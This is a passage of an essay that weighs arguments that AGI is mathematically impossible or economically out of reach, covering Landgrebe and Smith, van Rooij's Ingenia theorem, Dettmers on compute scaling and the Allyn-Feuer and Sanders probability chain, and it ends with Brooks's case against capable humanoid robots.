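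Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning involves a similar mistake. A learning algorithm adjusts a program until its answers to a set of examples are, on average, close to the right ones. A low average error is evidence of good performance on later cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. According to Landgrebe and Smith, people and their surroundings keep producing new distributions, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate.

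Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee. But the gamble doesn't show that non-ergodic processes are impossible to model, since a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. They acknowledge that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which in their view lack the recurrent patterns that would make them predictable. So the argument depends mostly on premise 4, which non-ergodicity does little to support. They also accept that language models capture mostly correct syntax, which means at least some patterns in a complex system can be learned.

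### Their answers to physics and to test scores

The reply from physics uses Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is a conjecture, and they think modern physics doesn't support it. Even if it is true, they argue, simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles and everything around them, and nobody could measure those. They add that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment.

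The last answer doesn't rule out AGI, because a living brain also follows only one path and can't predict an open environment. A simulated brain that responded to the world about as well as the person it came from would be an AGI. The second answer is much better, but it describes an obstacle to obtaining a model. Landgrebe and Smith, who are strict materialists, write that simulability in principle is compatible with their position. So although they call AGI mathematically impossible, their claim is closer to saying that we will never obtain the necessary knowledge.

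Landgrebe and Smith make a similar point about neural networks. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith note that this doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that intelligent behaviour is a stable function at all. That is a fair objection to anyone who treats the theorem as proof that AGI is coming, but it isn't evidence that training will fail.

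Their criticism of benchmarks, the standard tests that AI companies use to compare models, relies on several recent audits. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software problems, and the top systems scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently and finding material flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory, which suggests the answers had leaked into their training data. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test designed to limit leakage, leading models scored only about 23% at its release in 2025.

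Other kinds of test also have problems. When researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess the hidden options, which is difficult without having seen the questions. AI systems that grade other AI systems tend to give higher scores to longer answers. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous responses, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all of these problems as examples of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

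This is a good reason to distrust particular scores, but the errors don't all inflate the results. Some of the flawed SWE-bench tests rejected working solutions, which made models look worse. OpenAI also selected problems that a model had failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the drop to 23% partly reflects longer and harder tasks, and they concede that the audits provide no evidence that AGI is impossible.

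They do make one testable prediction, that machines won't be able to cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. Answers leaked into that material can't explain success on a problem nobody had solved, such as the 60-year-old Erdős problem for which ChatGPT supplied the main breakthrough, according to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026).

### Whether intelligence needs a perfect model

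William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, reviewed the book's argument before the 2026 restatement. His *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) separates two meanings of "cannot". The Epistemic Cannot means that people currently know of no mathematical method for modelling complex systems, while the Logical Cannot means that no such method could exist. Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but support only the first.

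Turing's proof about the halting problem establishes a Logical Cannot. No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, because assuming that such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of that kind. They argue that modelling complex systems would take a bigger advance than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never happen. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. He also notes that a complex systems textbook cited by Landgrebe and Smith describes such systems as algorithmic.

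Rapaport's more important objection is that AGI may not need a perfect model. A model is useful because it leaves things out. In an example he borrows from the physicist Frank Wilczek, the pilot of a hot-air balloon would gain nothing from a description of every atom in the gas. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that comes from mathematical proof. But human drivers don't have that reliability, and a car that crashed less often than they do would be good enough. People also misunderstand puns and freeze in emergencies, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

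This threatens both premise 2 and premise 3. Most researchers define AGI as matching a brain's results but not necessarily its inner workings, so in Rapaport's terms a simulation would be enough. Landgrebe and Smith say they reject alternative strategies later in their book, but the growth of language models since its first edition makes premise 2 harder to defend. Engineers built those models without a theory of the brain, and despite their limits, the models do far more than most people expected from systems that don't emulate a brain.

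Human learning also poses a problem for the argument. A child learns from a limited sample of past events in a changing world, with no guarantee that what it learns will still work tomorrow. If the lack of a guarantee made general intelligence impossible, people could not have it either. Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and say this is what they mean by intelligence. So at least one physical system is intelligent in their sense without a complete mathematical model of the world.

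Their best response is that the brain is itself a complex system, and that it responds to other complex systems without running a model, in a way that no algorithm can. They would then need to show which step in the brain's response an algorithm can't approximate, and neither premise 4 nor the gamble identifies one. This argument would also apply only to computers. It wouldn't rule out building an artificial complex system, perhaps by growing or evolving one, without being able to predict what it would do.

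### A proof about learning from human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to supply the kind of proof that Rapaport asks for. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation and that AGI is possible in principle, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They argue that learning to behave like a human from data is computationally intractable, which would make it permanently infeasible in all but trivially simple situations.

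They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who has perfect data and can use any machine-learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs of a situation $s$ and a human behaviour $b$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each situation is a string of up to $n$ bits, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in it, out of a larger set $B$ of possible behaviours. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program no longer than $K$ for an algorithm $A$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $A$ picks a human behaviour in a situation drawn at random, and let $g = |B_s|/|B|$ be the success rate of random guessing. The algorithm has to satisfy

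$$p_A \ge g + \epsilon(n)$$

and the search for it has to succeed with probability at least $\delta(n)$. If people might do any of 10 things in a situation and there are 1,000 possible behaviours, guessing works 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia has to beat that by only a small margin $\epsilon(n)$, and needs only a modest chance $\delta(n)$ of finding such an algorithm. Both can shrink as situations get more complex, as long as they shrink no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$.

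Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no tractable method can do this, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem. A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The theorem assumes, as most computer scientists do, that the large class of NP-hard problems has no tractable solution. If the time needed doubles with every added bit, a 100-bit problem takes about $10^{30}$ times as long as the smallest one.

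The proof connects Dr. Ingenia's task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone receives samples from a distribution, is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a tractable learning method, anyone could run it on the samples several times, test the resulting programs on fresh samples, and keep the best one. If that program beat chance, the first case would hold, and if it didn't, the second would. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

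Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems decoys. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a tractable way to make and join the pieces would also be a tractable way to make the whole.

The main objection comes from Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that $\mathcal{D}$ changes its meaning during the argument, from the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr. Ingenia's task to any distribution that a computer could sample from efficiently in the proof. The proof establishes that no tractable method can learn from every such distribution, and computer scientists have known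 since the 1980s that some efficiently computable functions can't be learned from examples. It does not establish whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

Guerzhoy shows that every step of the proof still works if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. It would also imply that an even simpler task, telling whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level, is intractable. Because the proof rules out things people have already done, it can't show how hard those things are.

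Learning methods can exploit the structure in real data. Photographs contain edges and objects, and the networks that classified ImageNet had a design suited to them. Human behaviour has structure too. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely produce random strings of letters. Guerzhoy compares the situation to a family of logic puzzles that is NP-hard as a whole, although many individual puzzles in it are easy. To show that human behaviour is intractable to learn, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and then prove that this distribution is one of the hard ones.

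One possible repair is to point out that people can follow algorithms with pen and paper, including some whose results are practically impossible to predict from examples. Someone could encrypt a message with a secret key, and no learner could predict the result without the key. But that would make the learning task impossible for an uninteresting reason, since a human observer couldn't predict the encrypted message either and an AGI doesn't have to.

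Van Rooij's group doesn't seem to have published a direct answer to Guerzhoy's objection. In a later review, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest treat the theorem as established and write that the sun will die out before machine learning creates AGI, but they don't discuss the objection. Guerzhoy considers one possible defence, that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently, but this doesn't fix the proof. Human behaviour may well belong to that class, but so do many distributions that look nothing like it, and the hard cases could all be among those.

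The objection leaves open whether learning human behaviour is tractable. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody has proved it is, and that people may never find a learning method well enough suited to the task. But even a repaired theorem would have limited consequences for AGI. It would cover learning from samples of behaviour, but not brain emulation, which would use scans of the brain. It would also be about reproducing human behaviour, which AGI doesn't require. A machine that designed good bridges by a method no human would think of would fail Dr. Ingenia's test but still be useful to bridge builders.

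### Whether only living things can find new uses

The last argument comes from biology. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), by Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, bases it on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an object presents to an agent with goals. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, prop up a window or scratch a name into a wall. Which use matters depends on who is holding it and what they want.

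Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver in advance, or deduce a new use from the old ones. In their view, an algorithm can only work within possibilities that its programmers defined beforehand, so it can't discover truly new affordances, which general intelligence must do all the time. Organisms can discover them because they constantly build and repair themselves. This gives them goals of their own, above all staying alive, so things in the world matter to them. They conclude that AGI is unachievable within the current algorithmic approach to AI.

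Even if nobody can list the uses, it doesn't follow that no algorithm can find them. Nobody can write out all the whole numbers, but a very short program can produce any of them. Roli and colleagues could answer that whole numbers follow a rule and uses don't. But a program doesn't need a rule for good uses if it can propose many ideas and test which work, much as people often do when they find a new use for something.

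Experiments give this reply some support. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding them only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. When the hiders locked the ramps in place, the seekers discovered that they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers hadn't known the simulation allowed.

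Koivisto and Grassini (2023) tested the idea more directly in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*. They asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, although the best human ideas matched or beat theirs.

Defenders of the biological argument can reasonably discount both results. The hide-and-seek agents lived in a simulation with fixed physics and a fixed set of movements, and the chatbots had been trained on millions of descriptions of what people do with boxes and candles. In neither experiment did a machine notice an opportunity in the open world and act on it because it needed to. Still, people also have a fixed set of muscles and senses, and they learn most of what they know about tools from others. These limits don't stop people from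 finding new uses for objects, so it isn't clear why they would stop machines.

The claim about self-maintenance has a different problem, which is that a machine can look for new ways to reach a goal someone gave it, even if only organisms have goals that are fully their own. An employee who fixes a leaking pipe with a bicycle inner tube has found a new use for the tube, even if someone else asked for the repair. Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do and don't specify where its goals must come from.

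The line between organisms and machines is also less sharp than the argument requires. Joshua Bongard and Michael Levin, in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), argue that many of the usual contrasts apply only to older kinds of machine. Both had already worked on xenobots, tiny moving structures that researchers built from frog cells after a computer search for promising designs. Xenobots are nowhere near intelligent. But if intelligence did turn out to require living material, engineers could in principle build with it, and the result would still be AGI, though a strange sort.

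### Consciousness and understanding

Some of the best-known arguments against AI are about whether a machine can understand, rather than what it can do. In 1980 John Searle described a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the person understands none of it, and that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either.

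Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle was right, but his Chinese room thought experiment assumes that the room gives good answers, so it can't be evidence that a machine would give bad ones. A machine that did every intellectual task as well as a person, without understanding or experiencing anything, would be an AGI in the sense used here. Searle also didn't claim that thinking machines are impossible, since, as Rapaport points out, he regarded human beings as biological machines.

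Consciousness would matter to whether AGI can exist if some intellectual task required it. Someone who believes such a task exists should be able to name it, and then anyone can check whether machines learn to do it.

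## The case that AGI is possible but will stay out of practical reach

Even if AGI is physically possible, it could cost too much, or use too much energy, for anyone ever to build it. A sceptic who takes this view needs to show that a general machine will always cost more than people can pay, but doesn't need to prove a theorem about minds.

Tim Dettmers makes a prominent recent argument of this kind in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). Dettmers is a professor known for methods that let large AI models run on modest hardware, and he does not doubt that current AI is useful. A month after the essay, he wrote that AI agents should write more than 90% of code and text, and that an AI model had produced over 95% of the essay, mostly from his dictation. His definition of AGI is broader than usual because it includes economically meaningful physical work. But most of his argument is about computing,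 so it would also apply to an AGI that did only intellectual tasks.

### The cost of moving data

A computer chip does arithmetic and moves numbers between its memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. Smaller transistors have greatly reduced the resources needed for arithmetic. According to Dettmers, they help much less with moving numbers, because the resources needed for that grow with the square of the distance. Processors keep data in several caches, which all use the same technology, and the bigger caches are slower because their contents are further away. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily fit 10 exaflops ($10^{19}$ operations a second) on one chip, but the memory couldn't deliver numbers fast enough to keep it busy.

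Dettmers concludes that the transformer, the design behind most large language models, is close to physically optimal. A transformer alternates between processing the information it has at hand and gathering information from further away in the text, and he thinks useful processing requires only these two steps. The constraint on data movement is real, but it doesn't show that the transformer is close to optimal. Even if every system has to do both, another design might need far fewer operations to get the same answer. *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a podcast on which Dettmers later appeared, closed with a list of things to watch in 2026 that included designs beyond the classic transformer.

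### Why each gain costs more than the last

Dettmers's central premise is that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources. He points to particle physics, where each generation of experiments costs far more than the last, and recent experiments have ruled out theories without producing better ones. He thinks ideas follow the same pattern, because most new ideas in a mature field refine old ones and add little.

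A simple formula, which isn't his, makes the argument easier to check. Suppose capability $C$ rises by a fixed amount $k$ whenever effective resources grow tenfold:

$$C = k\,(\log_{10} S + \log_{10} E + \log_{10} A)$$

$S$ is spending, $E$ is the amount of computation a dollar buys, and $A$ is how much a model gets out of each computation. For decades $E$ grew exponentially, so capability could rise steadily without exponential growth in spending. Dettmers claims that this growth has ended. He says that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on improvements that work only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and less precise numbers. Going from 16 bits per number to 8 and then to 4 saves a lot each time, but only a few bits are left to remove. He expects improvements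 in how engineers connect racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) partly supports this, finding that better GPU performance has generally come with higher prices and greater energy use. But other estimates of the remaining room for improvement are much larger. *Predicting GPU Performance*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, cites a 2020 estimate by the analyst Ajeya Cotra that the price of computation would fall by about six orders of magnitude before leveling off. At constant spending, that would add six tenfold steps in the formula.

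If $E$ stalls, and $A$ with it, all further progress has to come from spending, which can't sustain it for long. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Scaling that up tenfold three times would bring the upfront cost to $38 trillion, about a third of what the world produces in a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year and growing fourfold annually. Four more years of that growth would take it past $10 trillion. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* adds that a 100-gigawatt cluster would require changes throughout the economy, because every component needs its own mines, factories and permits, which take time.

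Dettmers is therefore right that the recent growth in spending must slow down, probably within a few years. He put the remaining useful scaling at "maybe one, maybe two more years". But logarithmic growth has no upper limit, so slow progress can still reach a fixed target. His argument rules out AGI only if AGI needs more computation than anyone can afford, and he never estimates how much it would need.

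The closest he comes is a comparison with biology. He writes that a primate's calorie intake predicts how many neurons it has, and that a pregnant woman couldn't get enough energy from food to support two larger brains. He concludes that human intelligence is already at a physical limit. Even if that is true, the limit applies to brains that run on food, and a data centre can draw on a power station. A limit at the human level also wouldn't rule out AGI, which only has to reach that level.

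### Robots that aren't worth building

Dettmers gives two reasons why machines won't take over physical work. One is that robots learn according to scaling laws much like those for language models, so they need enormous amounts of data, and physical data are expensive to collect. A company can copy text from the internet, but it has to run a real robot arm to find out what happens when the arm grips a wet plate.

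His other reason is lack of demand. Specialised machines already do factory work faster and more precisely than a general robot could, and he thinks most unsolved tasks aren't worth much money. For example, attaching a sleeve to a T-shirt is still unsolved, but he sees little profit in solving it. He can unload his dishwasher in two minutes, and he would rather fold his laundry himself than have a robot do it badly.

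In Chalmers's terms, this lack of demand would be a motivational defeater, but the argument isn't very convincing. Many households pay people to clean, and a robot that saved a family an hour a day would be worth a good deal even if no single chore took long. Dirk Bruere, a reader commenting on the essay, suggested care for elderly people and people with dementia as a high-value use. The cost of data is a more serious obstacle, but Dettmers doesn't show that it is permanent.

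### Idle chips and the 20-watt brain

Dan Fu, who leads research on low-level chip software at the AI computing company Together AI, replied within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply. Large training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4 often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical computing capacity, and running the finished models often uses less than 10%. Better software could recover some of the unused capacity. Fu also argued that the models of 2025 lagged behind the available hardware, because companies had trained them on older chips and not yet on clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs.

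These are good reasons to doubt that progress was about to stop in 2025, but they don't refute the longer-term argument. Raising hardware use from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, which is about 0.7 of a tenfold step, and it could happen only once. Full use is also unrealistic. If Dettmers is right, much of the hardware's arithmetic capacity sits idle because data can't reach it in time, so software can recover only part of that capacity.

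The human brain is stronger evidence against the claim that general intelligence is unaffordable. It runs on about 20 watts, so from birth to age 20 it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which would cost a few hundred dollars at ordinary electricity prices. Energy alone therefore can't put general intelligence out of reach. Evolving the brain's design took vastly more energy, but that doesn't increase the energy each new brain needs to run.

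Dettmers had already considered this in an older forum comment, posted as tim_dettmers. He wrote that the brain packs in computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer people will ever design. He argued that silicon that dense would overheat, and that nobody could manufacture it even if engineers could cool it. Stacking just a few layers of memory already produces so many defective chips that it is barely profitable.

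That may well be true of silicon, but AGI doesn't need to match a brain's size or power use. A gigawatt would power 50 million brains. If silicon needed a million times as much power as a brain for the same work, a one-gigawatt data centre could still run 50 human-level minds. They would be a terrible investment at roughly $760 million each to build, but AGI would exist. AGI also doesn't have to run on silicon. Bruere also asked about memristors, components that can store a number and compute with it in the same place, which would avoid much of the data movement. It is uncertain whether they will ever work at scale, but an argument that AGI will never be achieved has to account for them too.

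### The forecast after one year

One of the two years that Dettmers allowed has now passed. In September 2026, Roodman and Bye estimated for Epoch AI how quickly the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). They tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

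The price of computation has fallen far more slowly than that, so most of the decline must have come from other sources, including better models and software. In the formula, $A$ kept growing quickly even if $E$ didn't. So Dettmers could be wrong about AI even if he is right about chips.

The figure may not be reliable. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of price declines that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Competition may explain part of the early drop, and investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so the companies can charge less than their costs. Still, subsidies could hardly explain most of a 700-fold fall.

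A more important limitation is that the figure measures only the cost of tasks AI can already do. Tasks that no model can do have no price, so the figure leaves them out. To test whether scaling has stopped, we need evidence about what the best models can do.

Some of that evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts:

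$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i)$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th piece of text before seeing it. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Under the usual scaling laws, each further drop in loss requires multiplying the computation, which is Dettmers's premise in its most precise form.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, which evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Dettmers had expected scaling to be nearly exhausted by then.

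The acceleration may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was catching up by using two years of research and a backlog of computing power all at once. That seems quite plausible. If it is right, the acceleration is a poor guide to 2028, but some of the earlier slowdown also came from one company's engineering trouble rather than a physical limit.

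Lower loss also isn't the same as greater ability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of capability show no matching break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a long output, such as many steps of written reasoning.

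The indexes had also sped up earlier, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures showed none. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes by a pseudonymous writer, argues that OpenAI's pace doubled once in 2024 and Anthropic's once in late 2025, perhaps because both adopted the same kind of training at different times. If so, this was another improvement that works only once, as Dettmers would expect. But companies keep finding such improvements. The sceptic in *Will scaling work?*, a December 2023 essay written as a debate, thought AI companies needed 100,000 times more data than they had to reach AGI by scaling. They have since found other sources of progress, including reasoning and reinforcement learning.

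Hardware has improved too. Epoch AI's measure of the world's capacity to run AI agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of that growth came from buying more chips, so it is weak evidence of better performance per dollar. But the gap between the two figures suggests that newer hardware has improved most at moving data, which Dettmers expected to hold it back.

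A scaling limit should have begun to slow progress in 2026, but these measures show progress holding steady or speeding up. They don't show what will happen in 2027, though, and spending still can't grow fourfold a year for much longer.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Another way to argue that AGI is out of reach is to list every step that has to succeed. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry to an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They use "transformative AGI" to mean, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at or below the cost of a human. They estimated the probability of each step happening by 2043, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

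| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Someone invents a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| The cost of running an AGI falls below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
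| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Most of the steps look fairly likely on their own, but their combined probability is tiny. Someone who thinks AGI by 2043 is likely has to identify several estimates that are too low. Prices have fallen so fast that the 16% estimate for running costs now looks pessimistic, but changing it to 80% would raise the combined probability to only 2%.

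The standard objection to multiplying long chains of probabilities is that people tend to treat the steps as independent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who survives the early stages is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the later stages should go up.

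Suppose there are ten steps, and AGI is either an easy problem, in which case each step has a 95% chance, or a hard one, in which case each has a 25% chance. If the two cases are equally likely, any single step has a 60% chance. Multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. But the true chance of completing all ten is about 30%, because in the easy case they nearly all succeed together:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95)^{10} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.25)^{10} \approx 0.30$$

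Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem, so they made each probability conditional on the earlier steps instead of assuming independence. But their estimates for two later steps, 60% for robots and 46% for chips and power, still seem low. By the fourth step, AGIs already exist that learn faster than people and work for less than $25 an hour, and companies could set millions of them to designing robots and chip factories.

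The chain also leaves out alternative routes. An AGI that learned no faster than a person could still be useful, since its owner could train it once and then copy it. An efficient algorithm might run on existing chips, without a huge expansion of chip production. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if every step is necessary, and each overlooked route makes the product too low.

An AGI that does only intellectual work, at any price, doesn't need several of the steps, since it wouldn't have to be cheap, learn quickly or have a robot body. Keeping only the steps for developing the algorithms and avoiding the five kinds of derailment gives a probability of about 23%. This figure is rough, because the original probabilities assumed that the other steps had succeeded. But even a calculation famous for its pessimism then gives AGI in this narrower sense a substantial chance within twenty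 years.

### Why "not by 2043" doesn't mean "never"

Even if 0.4% were exactly right, it would only be the probability that transformative AGI arrives by 2043. Spread evenly over the twenty years from 2023, it is a yearly chance of about 0.02%. If that chance stayed constant, transformative AGI would still arrive eventually, with a 50% chance of arriving within about 3,500 years.

There is also little reason to expect the yearly chance to stay that low. Many of the steps are improbable mainly because twenty years is a short time. Robot makers who need until 2060 would miss the deadline but still build their robots. A war that destroyed the leading chip factories might delay progress by a decade or two, and afterwards people could rebuild them.

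Dettmers at least identifies an obstacle that could be permanent, since the physics of moving data will not change. But the same physics applies to the brain, which moves its data on 20 watts. The obstacle would be permanent only if every artificial design remained so much less efficient than the brain that nobody could afford to build even one AGI.

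## The case that capable humanoid robots will never arrive

Nobody seems to have proposed a theorem that rules out capable robots, as Penrose and others have for AGI. The human body shows that a physical system can do housework, so the sceptical case rests on engineering obstacles. Robots lack a good sense of touch, have too little data to learn from, can hurt people when they fall, wear out, and may lose the market to cheaper machines that do one job each. Many of these arguments come from Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoids since 1992 and whose former company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of them. To conclude that capable humanoids will never arrive, a sceptic has to show that at least one of these obstacles is permanent.

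### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that computers can fairly easily reach an adult's level at draughts or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility is extremely hard. He explained this, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grabbing for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain has become very good at these things and they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it hard because they aren't very good at it. An engineer who judges tasks by how hard they feel will therefore often mistake the harder one to automate for the easier one.

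Brooks (2026) gives the example of parcel delivery. A nine-year-old can climb out of a van, walk up a staircase they have never seen to a dark porch, and put a light package in a bin with an unfamiliar handle. In January 2026, Brooks knew of no laboratory robot that came close to doing this.

*14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) lists several things such a child does without noticing. Robots have to pick an object out of a crowded scene, work out where to grasp it, and find somewhere safe to put their feet. They have to plan how to reach the spice bottle at the back of the shelf, and replan when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen. They also need context to judge whether a nursing home resident's uneven step is normal or means they are about to stumble. These are largely problems of intelligence, so better AI should help with them more than with worn-out fingers.

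Moravec's paradox is a rule of thumb with plenty of exceptions. For example, robots were welding car bodies decades before any computer could write a decent essay. The paradox also concerns the order in which abilities arrive, and Moravec expected robots to catch up with people within decades.

The long record of failure is slightly better evidence for "never". Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled hand stacking blocks at MIT in 1961, and the most common robot hand is still a mid-1960s design with two parallel fingers that open and close. If the alternative to "never" were a steady 1% chance of success each year, 65 years of failure would multiply the odds of "never" by about 1.9 ($1/0.99^{65}$). Even that figure overstates the case for "never", because for most of those years researchers lacked today's computers and learning methods.

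### Touch

In his 2025 essay, Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with around 1,000 at each fingertip, and muscles and tendons also sense stretch and force. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

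Brooks also argues that nobody knows how to present touch to a learning system. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to prepare those signals. Speech recognisers receive sound split into frequency bands by techniques developed for telephone networks. Image classifiers have a structure inspired by the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text divided into tokens, and writing was already a technology for storing language. People have no comparable tradition of recording, transmitting and replaying touch. Yet in 2025 Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoids on video of people at work, which does not record the forces involved.

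Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed to Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that someone without touch can't pull the right object out of a bag pocket they can't see into. A manipulation researcher who signed as Oliver was more impressed by how quickly the woman with the matches adapted after a lifetime of relying on her fingertips. His group's soft robot hand can handle objects for long periods without sensors because its flexible material adjusts to their shape. He still agreed that dexterity will ultimately need sensing.

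Another reader suggested that robots could use senses people lack, such as infrared or ultrasound. Driverless cars already do this. Waymo's use lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Brooks said he had no objection to other sensors, only to the claim that ordinary cameras are enough. But lidar works from far away, while grip and slip happen where the finger touches the object, often out of view, so a substitute for touch would probably have to be in or near the hand. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #8* describes one cheap candidate, microphones near the points of contact, which could help a robot tell whether an object is solid.

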